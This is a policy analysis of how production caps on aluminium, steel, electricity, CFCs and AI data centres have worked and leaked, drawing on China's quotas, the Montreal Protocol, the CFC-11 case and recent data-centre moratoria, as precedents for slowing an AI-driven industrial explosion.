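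China made 45.05 million tonnes of primary aluminium in 2025 and is on course for more than 46 million in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (2026) ("China's Primary Aluminium Output Expected to Top 46 Million Tonnes This Year, a Record"). This could happen without cheating, because the government caps each smelter's rated capacity, and a well-run smelter can produce a little more than that. The consultants AZ Global put effective capacity at 45.26 million tonnes. But output in the first ten months of 2026 ran at about 46.6 million tonnes a year, so even experts on one of the world's most closely watched industries disagree by about 3%.

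The cap seems to be slowing growth. Output rose by an average of nearly 13% a year in the two decades to 2024, but by 3.5% in the first ten months of 2026. Prices are high, profits are strong and smelters are running at full capacity, so companies would probably build more smelters if they could. The cap also benefits companies that already own smelters, much as the production cuts of the 1980s benefited Japanese chipmakers. That may help explain why it has survived for nine years.

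Steel has been harder to control. Since 2014 steelmakers have had to retire old capacity before adding new plants, but loopholes let capacity persist or even grow, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026). If a company can count a furnace that has stood idle for years, for example, it can retire that furnace and open one that makes steel. Local governments had little reason to object because they often cared more about investment and jobs, according to *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?* by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish-registered research group. CREA found that the policy did more to modernise steelworks than to shrink the industry.

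New rules in May 2026 require most steel mills to close 1.5 tonnes of capacity for every tonne they build, up from 1.25, according to SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT issues more strict capacity replacement policy for steel industry* (2026). Companies that are merging must close only 1.25 tonnes. If companies eventually replaced every steelworks at the higher ratio, national capacity would fall by a third. The government is also tightening oversight of idle and split quotas and, after two years, will let companies transfer capacity only through mergers.

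### How Beijing's energy targets reach a factory

China has also tried to limit energy use across all industries. Its "dual control" policy sets targets for total energy consumption and for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. The central government writes national targets into its five-year plans and divides them among the provinces. Provincial officials decide which local factories should cut back. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, checks each province's progress.

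In early 2021 seven provinces and regions, including the big exporters Guangdong and Zhejiang, missed their targets, and the NDRC pressed them to do better, according to Caixin's *NDRC Pushes Provinces to Boost Energy Efficiency* (2021). Dong and Feng note in *China's "dual-control" implementation* that the NDRC issued its first quarterly reviews with warnings for individual provinces that summer. Jiangsu limited its steel mills to 30–50% of capacity until the end of September, according to SteelOrbis' *NDRC issues dual control system of energy consumption to control steel output*.

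Power stations were running short of coal at the same time. The shortage and the targets together led to power cuts and factory closures across much of the country in September 2021, and their effects are hard to separate. But China Policy's *emissions-focussed dual control scheme coming in 15th 5-year plan* describes a wider pattern of provinces shutting factories on short notice to meet their targets. The targets could clearly stop production, but they did so wastefully, because officials who had let energy use run too high early in the year had to make sudden cuts later.

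The government soon loosened the limits. It stopped counting renewable energy towards the totals and gave poorer provinces more room to catch up, according to Dialogue Earth's *China to loosen energy consumption caps, and focus on energy intensity*. It is now replacing energy targets with carbon targets. The plan for 2026–2030 requires a 17% cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and new rules make local governments and Communist Party committees accountable for meeting their carbon targets. A limit on total emissions will be secondary at first, according to Enerdata's *China unveils plan for carbon targets and new emission controls*.

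Limiting carbon intensity makes sense as climate policy, but it would barely slow an industrial explosion. If the economy doubled every year, a 17% cut in carbon intensity would still let emissions rise almost 27-fold in five years. Even a strict limit on total emissions would do little if the new factories ran on solar power.

### Smelters move to Indonesia

Chinese companies that can't expand at home are building smelters abroad. Moezbar and Hasan found that 34 of Indonesia's 45 projects for aluminium and alumina (refined ore) have links to Chinese investors. If every project went ahead, Indonesia's smelting capacity would rise from about one million tonnes in 2025 to 14.5 million in 2030, almost a third of China's cap.

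That is probably too high, because companies have announced nearly eight million tonnes of this but have not begun to build it. Market sources told S&P Global they expected 7.6 million tonnes within about two years, which would still be a large leak. Some of the metal goes back to China, which took 46% of Indonesia's primary aluminium exports in the first ten months of 2025, according to Argus' *Viewpoint*.

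China's cap isn't the only reason Chinese companies are building aluminum smelters in Indonesia. Indonesia banned exports of bauxite, the raw ore, in 2023 to attract factories, and its sovereign wealth fund is paying for a smelter of its own. War in the Middle East has also reduced output there and raised prices. Chinese companies had already built ports and power stations in Indonesia to process nickel, so they could add smelters quickly. The cap gave them a strong reason to build there, but some would probably have done so without it.

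Old equipment can also be moved abroad. Reuters reports that the first phase of a new smelter in Angola uses machinery from China, probably from a plant that its owner closed to make room for a new one. The closure would have counted as a reduction under China's rules, even though the machines kept making aluminium. An international cap would need inspectors to watch the old equipment being destroyed, or to count it again wherever it went.

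Moving smelters also moves their electricity use. The full Indonesian programme, including ore refining, would need 229 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is a million MWh) a year, about two-thirds of the electricity Indonesia generated in 2024. Much of it would come from private coal plants that serve a single factory or industrial park. Moezbar and Hasan link 9.8 GW of coal capacity to the aluminium industry, more generating capacity than the Allies allowed all of Germany in 1946. Most of that coal capacity is not yet running.

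### Choosing what an electricity quota should count

No treaty limits how much electricity a country may generate, but such a treaty could slow an industrial explosion considerably. If generation doubled in four years, as Binder expects, and every two years after that, it would be 16 times today's level after a decade. A quota that let it grow by 3% a year would hold the increase to 34%. Factories would find ways to use less power, so output could grow faster than generation, but smelters and data centres would still need a great deal of electricity.

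Negotiators would first have to choose between limiting installed capacity, in gigawatts, and limiting the energy produced, in terawatt-hours (TWh). Capacity is easier to inspect because a power station is large and stays in one place. But a gigawatt of nuclear power typically produces about 8 TWh a year, and a gigawatt of solar panels less than 2 TWh. A limit in gigawatts would therefore favour plants that run day and night. Owners could also run existing plants longer, much as China's smelters have produced more metal from the same capacity.

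A limit on the energy produced each year would match what factories actually use. It could be combined with a somewhat higher ceiling on capacity, as in the 1946 steel limits. Output would be the real limit, and the capacity ceiling would stop a country from building a large reserve of power stations and switching them on after leaving the treaty.

Unlike China's relaxed energy targets, the quota would have to include renewables. Otherwise, robots could cover deserts with solar panels and industry could keep doubling. An electricity quota would not cover factories that burn gas or coal directly for heat. China's original limits counted all energy, and a cap meant to limit waste heat would have to do the same. However, direct fuel use is harder to measure than electricity.

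### A baseline for poorer countries

If the quota froze every country at its present level, poor countries would stay poor. Indonesia generated 350 TWh of electricity in 2024, or roughly 1,200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a person, about a tenth of the American figure. A quota could take need into account, as the Allies did in setting consumption allowances for Germany and as China has in making concessions to its poorer provinces.

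Suppose a hypothetical rule let every country generate either its present amount of electricity or 5,000 kWh a person, whichever was greater. Indonesia could then quadruple its supply. But foreign companies could use the extra allowance to run smelters or data centres for customers elsewhere, so a generous baseline could create the same leak that China's cap did, on a much larger scale. The extra electricity would be enough to make about 70 million tonnes of aluminium a year, nearly as much as the whole world makes now.

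One solution would be to count the electricity used to make exported goods against the quota of the country that buys them. The nearest precedent is the European Union's carbon border levy, which charges importers for emissions from making certain goods. Customs officials could fairly easily estimate the electricity used to make a tonne of aluminium. This would be much harder for a robot with thousands of parts from a dozen countries, or for AI services that a data centre sells over the internet, and nobody has tried either on this scale.

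### Private power plants

A quota enforced through national grids would miss plants that aren't connected to them. Indonesia restricted new coal plants in 2022 but exempted private ones that serve industries the government considers strategic. *Out of sight, out of control* (Hasan and Hummer, 2026) reports that private plants accounted for 4.49 GW of the 5.4 GW net increase in coal capacity that a global tracker recorded between July 2024 and July 2025. Companies also have a reason to build their own plants when a local grid refuses them a connection.

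The treaty would have to count every generator above a certain size, whoever owned it. Hasan and Hummer found 60 private coal units below 30 megawatts (MW) in Indonesia, totaling 722 MW. A 30 MW threshold would miss less than 4% of the country's private coal capacity today. Under a strict quota, though, companies might build hundreds of small units to stay below the threshold. Officials could prevent this by adding up the capacity of all generators on one site or under one owner. China's new steel rules are meant to stop a similar trick involving split quotas.

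### Satellite pictures and grid records

Inspectors could start by comparing each country's declarations with satellite images and grid records. Outsiders can count power plants quite well, as they have in Indonesia. Hasan and Hummer's independent tally of private coal plants in operation there came to 20,052 MW, within 1% of the 19,932 MW reported by a government-backed energy partnership. However, the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy because the partnership used some of the same tracking data.

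The two sources differed much more on private coal plants under construction, with 3.6 GW in the tracker and 5.5 GW in the partnership's count. The tracker also listed some finished plants late. About 1.5 GW of the capacity it added in the year to July 2025 had been running since before 2024, and one unit had started in 2021. In an economy that doubled every year, a delay of three or four years would make an inspection almost useless. Chinese builders completed one private coal plant in Indonesia 13 months after breaking ground.

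Satellites can help find construction earlier. Recent images showed a new 150 MW unit going up at an aluminium project in North Kalimantan, in a phase that another tracking group had listed as cancelled. But images can't show exactly how much electricity a plant produces. Grid operators meter this, and inspectors could ask for their data. At a private plant, inspectors would need to install their own sealed meters.

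They could then check the readings against the factory's output. The first phase of the same North Kalimantan project should make 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 7.3 TWh of electricity. Its 1.06 GW coal plant would have to run at nearly 80% of capacity to supply that much. If the company declared only half as much electricity, its aluminium sales would show that the figure was too low. They could also check coal deliveries, because a plant that burns more coal than its declared output requires is probably generating more electricity than it declares.

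These methods would work less well for solar power. A solar farm needs no fuel, and a company could spread panels over thousands of roofs and store the electricity in batteries on site. Inspectors can use satellite images to measure the panels' area and estimate their output, but they have never tried to enforce a national limit this way. Nuclear plants would be easier to monitor, since IAEA inspectors already visit many of them.

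### What could happen to a country that exceeded its quota

The Allies dismantled surplus plants in Germany, and China's government closes illegal smelters. No international body could do either to a major power. Other members could refuse to sell it generators, transformers and solar panels, much as the Allies limited Germany's production of heavy electrical equipment. This might work against a country that imports them, but it would have little effect on China, which makes most of the world's solar panels and large amounts of everything else a power station needs.

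The largest untested step would be for a major power to limit its own electricity supply while it could still grow quickly. China has shown that a government can hold back one profitable industry for years, but its smelting companies accepted the limit partly because they could expand in Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Angola. A worldwide quota would remove that option, giving the same companies much more reason to fight it.

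## The Montreal Protocol: production caps backed by trade penalties

China's smelting companies could expand in Indonesia because China's cap applied only within its borders. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, dealt with this problem for a group of industrial chemicals by limiting production in every member country and banning trade in the chemicals with non-members. Every country eventually signed, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), so the treaty is the best precedent for a worldwide production quota.

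The best-known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and insulating foam. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, a gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

### Counting production, imports and exports

Each member has one limit on how much it produces and another on how much it consumes. The UN office that runs the treaty publishes its text, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* gives the formula:

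consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials first multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a tonne does. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines production to exclude whatever a country destroys, recycles or uses up in making other chemicals.

Suppose a country makes 60,000 tonnes of a chemical with a weight of 1 and 50,000 tonnes of another with a weight of 0.8. Its weighted production is 60,000 + 40,000 = 100,000 tonnes. If it imports 10,000 weighted tonnes and exports 30,000, its consumption is 80,000. A rule that halved production and consumption would let it make 50,000 weighted tonnes and consume 40,000.

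Both limits are necessary because with only a production limit, the country could close its plants and import what it needed, and with only a consumption limit, it could keep the plants running and export everything. Exports to non-members were another loophole, so from 1993 countries could no longer subtract them when calculating their consumption. If 5,000 of the country's 30,000 tonnes of exports went to non-members, its consumption would count as 85,000 tonnes.

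A chip quota could use the same formula, with computing power in H100 equivalents instead of ozone weights. It would cover countries that buy chips as well as the few that make them. But it would miss computing power that a company rents from a data centre abroad, because no chip crosses a border. Exemptions can also weaken a quota, and the International Ozone Commission notes that factories are releasing more of some chemicals exempted as ingredients than scientists expected.

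### The schedule, the grace period and the fund

The original limits, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, were modest. Members would hold CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Members later brought the cuts forward and extended them to a complete ban, as the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* show.

| Limit on CFCs | Developed countries | Developing countries |
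|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | – | January 2005 |
| 75% cut | January 1994 | – |
| 85% cut | – | January 2007 |
| Ban, with possible essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Members could tighten the limits quickly because no single country had a veto. Under the 1987 text, if members couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of their consumption could cut the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the decision would bind all members after six months. MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States or China block any cap on chips. But neither country is likely to accept majority voting on something as valuable as AI. And an industry that doubles every year would grow by about 40% during even a six-month wait.

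The 1986 baseline solved another problem that a chip cap would face. Companies couldn't raise their country's allowance by making more CFCs during the negotiations, because the year that counted was already over. Negotiators made an exception for some plants already under construction. Developing countries had a later baseline, which gave them some reason to produce more in the years that would count.

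Developing countries also had ten more years before the freeze and 14 more before the ban. The delay was tolerable because their use of CFCs could grow only so fast. In an industrial explosion, a country that started with 1% of the world's factories and doubled them every year would end a ten-year grace period with ten times as many as the whole world had at the start. Poorer countries would need a fixed allowance instead, such as a set amount of electricity per person.

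The protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries meet their obligations. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 2023 round was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). These sums are small because the fund only has to help countries switch to other chemicals. No fund of this kind could compensate a country for giving up a year of explosive growth, since the country could lose as much as its entire annual output.

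### The ban on trade with non-members

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the trade rules. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs and refuse to import those products from non-members. They promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help non-members make CFCs.

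A country that stayed outside the protocol therefore could not buy CFCs from members or sell CFCs to them. Companies had little to gain by moving a factory there, because they could export only to other non-members, and that market shrank as more countries joined.

The ban exempts any non-member that obeys the limits and reports its data, if the members agree that it has. A similar clause in a chip treaty could let Taiwan keep selling chips without China having to accept it as a member.

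Negotiators were less sure about products made with CFCs but not containing any, so the treaty only required members to study whether they could restrict these imports. A cap on AI chips would face this difficulty with all kinds of goods. A car built by robots might contain no AI chip, and customs officers could not tell by inspecting it how much computing power had gone into making it. In an automated economy, banning everything made with AI chips would come close to banning all trade.

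### A large fall in production

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 a year in 2002–2012, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). Most of the remaining emissions leaked from old foam and equipment. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around the middle of this century.

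It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade ban. Countries also joined because the fund would help them, they wanted to protect the ozone layer, and chemical companies had found replacements. But negotiators did mean the trade limits to attract members. The Ozone Secretariat's *Final Report* from an early working group records a proposal to stop exports to non-members in 1991 instead of 1993, as an incentive to join.

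### The secret production of CFC-11

After 2010, no country was supposed to make CFC-11 for uses that would release it into the air. Montzka and colleagues measured the gas at remote sites around the world and found that its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast afterwards. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase.

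The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air carrying extra CFC-11 also began carrying other industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

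A month later, UN Environment (2018) noted that investigations by the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to eight factories in China. The following year, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, confirmed a source in China by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries gases. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the source of the rest, and most other regions have no station close enough to measure their emissions.

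The treaty's members resolved in 2018 to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions", according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. China's environment ministry sent inspectors to foam companies and told local authorities to run their own checks, Reuters reported (2018). Officials investigated 1,172 businesses, shut two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, according to the trade magazine Cooling Post. In the country's first prosecution of this kind, a company that had used 850 tonnes over three years lost about $300,000 in fines and confiscated profits, or only about $350 per tonne, and an employee went to prison for ten months, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*.

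Global emissions then fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*. They estimate that the whole episode will delay the ozone layer's recovery by a global average of five to 16 months.

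The inspections probably helped, but the amount officials seized equaled less than half a percent of eastern China's yearly increase in emissions. Other producers may have stopped because they feared a visit. Some may have stopped before the publicity, since Chipperfield and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals had already dropped around 2016 and 2017.

The trade ban played no direct part, because it applies to non-members and China was a member. The treaty has no inspectors, so it depended on China to search its own factories. China did so, but the known offenders were companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little reason to protect them. A government secretly building its own chip plants would not be so helpful.

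### Five years is too long in a fast-growing economy

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the public learned of it in 2018. The five-year delay was tolerable because the secret production didn't keep multiplying. A secret automated industry could use its output to build more factories, so the harm from late detection would grow exponentially with the delay. The table shows how many times larger such an industry would be when inspectors found it.

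| Time before detection | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| One year | 2 | 4 |
| Two years | 4 | 16 |
| Five years, as with CFC-11 | 32 | 1,024 |

A project that began with 0.1% of the world's industry and doubled every year would still be small after five years, at about 3% of the original total. One that began with 1% would have reached 32%, and might be too powerful for anyone to shut down. To stop either project before it grew by a fifth, inspectors would have to find it and governments would have to agree on a response within about three months.

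Factories should be quicker to detect than secret CFC-11 production was. Scientists had to infer that production from tiny changes in a gas that was also leaking from millions of old products, whereas satellites can photograph a power station under construction. Excess chip production would be harder to detect, because no emissions measurable from a distance would reveal that a plant was making more than it declared. Human sources may matter more for chips. In the CFC-11 case, journalists and campaigners needed only about a month to point to particular factories after Montzka and colleagues reported the problem.

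Even after this scare, governments have been slow to improve the monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on terms for the host countries or on measures against illegal trade. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty covers, still don't match what scientists measure in the air.

### Chips and electricity have no harmless substitute

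As with CFCs, a small number of factories make a small number of important chips, which is useful for capping production. Electricity generation is more dispersed, because every country does it and a new generator can be anything from a nuclear plant to a rooftop solar panel.

The comparison is much weaker on substitutes. Ozone damage was an unwanted side effect of CFCs, and companies could replace them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. Chemical companies could sell the replacements, so a ban on their old product created a market for a new one. In an industrial explosion, governments would be trying to prevent fast growth itself. Anything that replaced AI chips well enough to satisfy their buyers would also let factories keep multiplying, and solar panels would do the same under a limit on coal power.

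There is a partial exception if governments mainly fear superintelligence. A chip that could run a factory robot but not train a powerful AI model would be a real substitute, and Nvidia or its rivals could make money selling it, but it would not slow industrial growth.

Existing chipmakers might still profit from a quota, as Japanese companies did in the 1980s. They would earn more on each chip but give up enormous growth in sales. ASML would lose more, since a fixed number of fabs would need few new machines. Owners of existing power stations would gain from a limit on electricity, while companies that build new ones would lose.

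Substitutes can also cause new problems. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. Production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, 36 years after the original treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). A chip cap would need to cover new designs within months of their release, or companies could switch to chips the rules did not yet name.

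### Trade penalties against a self-sufficient country

A trade ban works by denying a country something it can't make. Even China now needs foreign lithography machines and memory for its best AI chips, so a ban on selling them to countries that refuse to join would hurt those countries. The ban's effect would fade as China learned to make the machines and memory itself, and a country with millions of robots could learn faster.

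Suppose, using invented figures, that a large country refuses to join a growth cap and loses all its foreign trade. The loss shrinks its economy by 20% and lengthens the economy's doubling time from 12 months to 18. Five years later, the economy would be about eight times its original size, while that of a member capped at 3% annual growth would be only 16% larger. If the holdout's doubling time stayed at 12 months, it would recover the initial 20% loss in about four months.

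The penalty could work if it kept the holdout from getting an input its factories need. Without advanced chips, for instance, its robots might have nothing to control them. Members would have to control every important source of the input and start the ban before the holdout could build its own supply or a large stockpile.

Countries that banned trade with a holdout would also bear some of the cost themselves. Members of the Montreal Protocol lost very little by refusing to buy a few chemicals from a few small countries, but refusing to trade with China or the United States would be very expensive, and more so each year if the holdout's goods kept getting cheaper. Some members would be tempted to resume trade, and the holdout could offer them robots in return.

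## Data-centre moratoria and limits on grid connections

A government can stop a data centre by refusing it land, a permit or a grid connection, which is much faster than agreeing a treaty like the Montreal Protocol and tightening it over decades. AI chips are useless without power, so these refusals restrict computing directly, although most of the officials behind them were worried about electricity supplies rather than AI.

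### Singapore's pause and quotas

Singapore is small, has little room for solar panels and generates nearly all its electricity from gas. In 2019 its government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped approving them on state land that companies already held. By 2020 data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity. The pause needed no new law because the state owns most of the land.

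In 2022 Singapore replaced its pause on new data centres with a competition for a small quota. Entrants had to show that for every 100 watts their computers used, cooling and other equipment would use no more than 30. In July 2023 officials chose four winners from more than 20 proposals: Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. They shared about 80 MW, less than 6% of the country's existing capacity of roughly 1,400 MW. In 2024 the government promised at least 300 MW more. A second competition opened in December 2025 and offered at least 200 MW.

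This is probably the closest any government has come to a working quota on computing. However, it limits only power, so the winners can install better chips at any time.

### Dublin's grid restrictions

Ireland restricted grid connections instead of land. Data centres, most of them around Dublin, used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge each new application by whether the local network had room, and whether the data centre could generate its own power or use less when supplies ran short. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect any more data centres in Dublin before 2028, which was in practice a moratorium there.

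Even so, data centres' share of Irish electricity rose to 22% by 2024. Companies that already had connection agreements kept building, and others filled half-empty sites with more computers. A pause that exempts existing agreements can therefore take years to have much effect.

The regulator revised its policy in December 2025. A large new data centre can now connect if it provides generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that could meet its full demand. It must also get at least 80% of its yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, but it has six years to reach that level. Grid companies still consider location, so a project in a crowded part of Dublin may have to wait.

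### New York's executive order

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause large data centres, through an executive order by Governor Kathy Hochul. The order directs the state's environment department to set aside applications from data centres that can use 50 MW or more for any permit the department has the discretion to refuse. These can include wetlands, air and water permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

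The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains. It also exempts applications the department judged complete before 14 July. Routine registrations and local government approvals can continue.

Hochul says she is concerned that ordinary customers could pay for grid upgrades that serve data centres. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to the state's grid, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, until mid-2027, but the order sets no deadline.

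The legislature had passed a bill in June for a one-year pause with a 20 MW threshold. Hochul had not signed it when the order came out. The order therefore did not cover projects between 20 and 50 MW, but they could still be paused if Hochul and the legislature agree on a lower threshold.

### Two pauses in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit data centres of any size waiting for a connection. They could not approve any of these projects until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT had received requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of this was for data centres. Each project had to disclose its owners, tax breaks, water supply and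 expected power use, and ERCOT would refuse to connect any that did not comply.

On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to the state's environmental regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, but work on permits continued. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 permitting actions that two campaign groups found in the weeks after the order, including stormwater approvals for 11 projects. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approvals, not processing, and that the state had approved no permits, which is hard to reconcile with the stormwater approvals.

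Part of the problem was an automated system that kept issuing construction permits for about a month, according to Hawking (2026) in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*. The commission suspended the permits, shut down its whole automated filing system and required applicants to submit paper forms.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on communities, and the commission resumed reviewing permits after a pause of less than eight weeks. Hinojosa takes office in January, so developers have about two months to win approvals before a new moratorium.

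The pause on grid connections appears to have lasted longer than the pause on permits. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects and planned to present its full findings on 10 December.

### Local bans

Most American moratoria are local. A county or town typically stops accepting zoning applications for data centres for some months while it writes permanent rules. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that 127 US jurisdictions besides New York State had moratoria by August. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD, a trade publication. Loudoun has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

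Opponents of data centres complain mainly about electricity bills. Researchers at four universities projected that data centres would raise average US electricity costs by 6–29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states. Korolov also cites a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, up from 42% a year earlier.

State legislatures have found it harder to act. By July, lawmakers in 15 states had proposed moratoria (Long and Webb, 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). Only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor, and neither governor signed.

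### The proposed national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. Unlike the state measures, the bill is justified mainly by concerns about AI itself. The Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with warnings from AI researchers and company heads about lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction.

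The bill would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need, whatever the owner says the site is for. It doesn't exempt hospitals or universities.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the wealth it creates, and let communities reject data centres. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. These conditions are broad enough that opponents could argue for years about whether Congress had met them, so the pause might last much longer than New York's.

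The bill would let the Energy Department inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits to companies that broke the rules. The department would also publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, including its energy and water use. The bill sets no fine for building illegally.

To limit leakage, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. That would currently rule out exports to almost every country, including American allies. The ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, except that one country would impose it alone. Its effect would depend on whether officials applied it to chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

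Support for a national moratorium has grown from a low base. In June, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national pause. The party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, did not endorse it, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill to pass. The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach a vote, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026).

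Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, still firmly opposes the bill. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump's administration wants more data centres, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Why a refusal costs so little

A developer needs several approvals before opening a large data centre. The land must be zoned for it, and a council can reject the application or suspend all such applications. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, then decides whether to sign a connection agreement. Construction also requires a building permit, and inspectors usually have to approve the finished building before anyone can use it.

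Officials can stop a project at any of these stages by withholding a signature. Developers come to them, so they don't have to search for violators. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), ERCOT began carrying out Abbott's August order by announcing that it would not meet its schedule for sending local utilities a set of notices about large projects. A company that built despite a refusal would have an illegal building and no electricity. By comparison, MIRI's draft treaty would need a chip register and inspectors in every advanced chip plant.

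These controls still have gaps. A governor's order does little if the agency's software keeps approving applications, as the Texas commission's automated system shows. Companies can also avoid a threshold by building smaller, and Davis Polk suggests that clients in New York consider shrinking projects below 50 MW. New York's order counts adjoining buildings as one data centre, so it would still cover two 40 MW halls built side by side, but a company could build them in different towns and connect them by fibre-optic cable.

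Most of the cost of refusing data centres falls on developers rather than on the state that refuses them. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the projects halted in New York at $10 billion. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost developers up to $15 billion. The state loses some tax revenue and jobs, but it gives up less than China does when it holds back an industry it already depends on.

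### Where the blocked projects went

Singapore is the clearest example of relocation. Developers who couldn't build there built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were cheaper. Market researchers counted about 10 MW of data centres in Johor in 2021 and more than 1,000 MW in 2024, including sites still in planning or under construction. Cheap land would have attracted some of these projects anyway. But the increase was more than ten times the 80 MW that Singapore awarded in its first competition, so the pause almost certainly did not reduce the region's total computing power.

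Data centres can move more easily than smelters because their output travels by cable. A company training an AI model rarely minds if the chips are a thousand kilometres from its customers. Some companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit.

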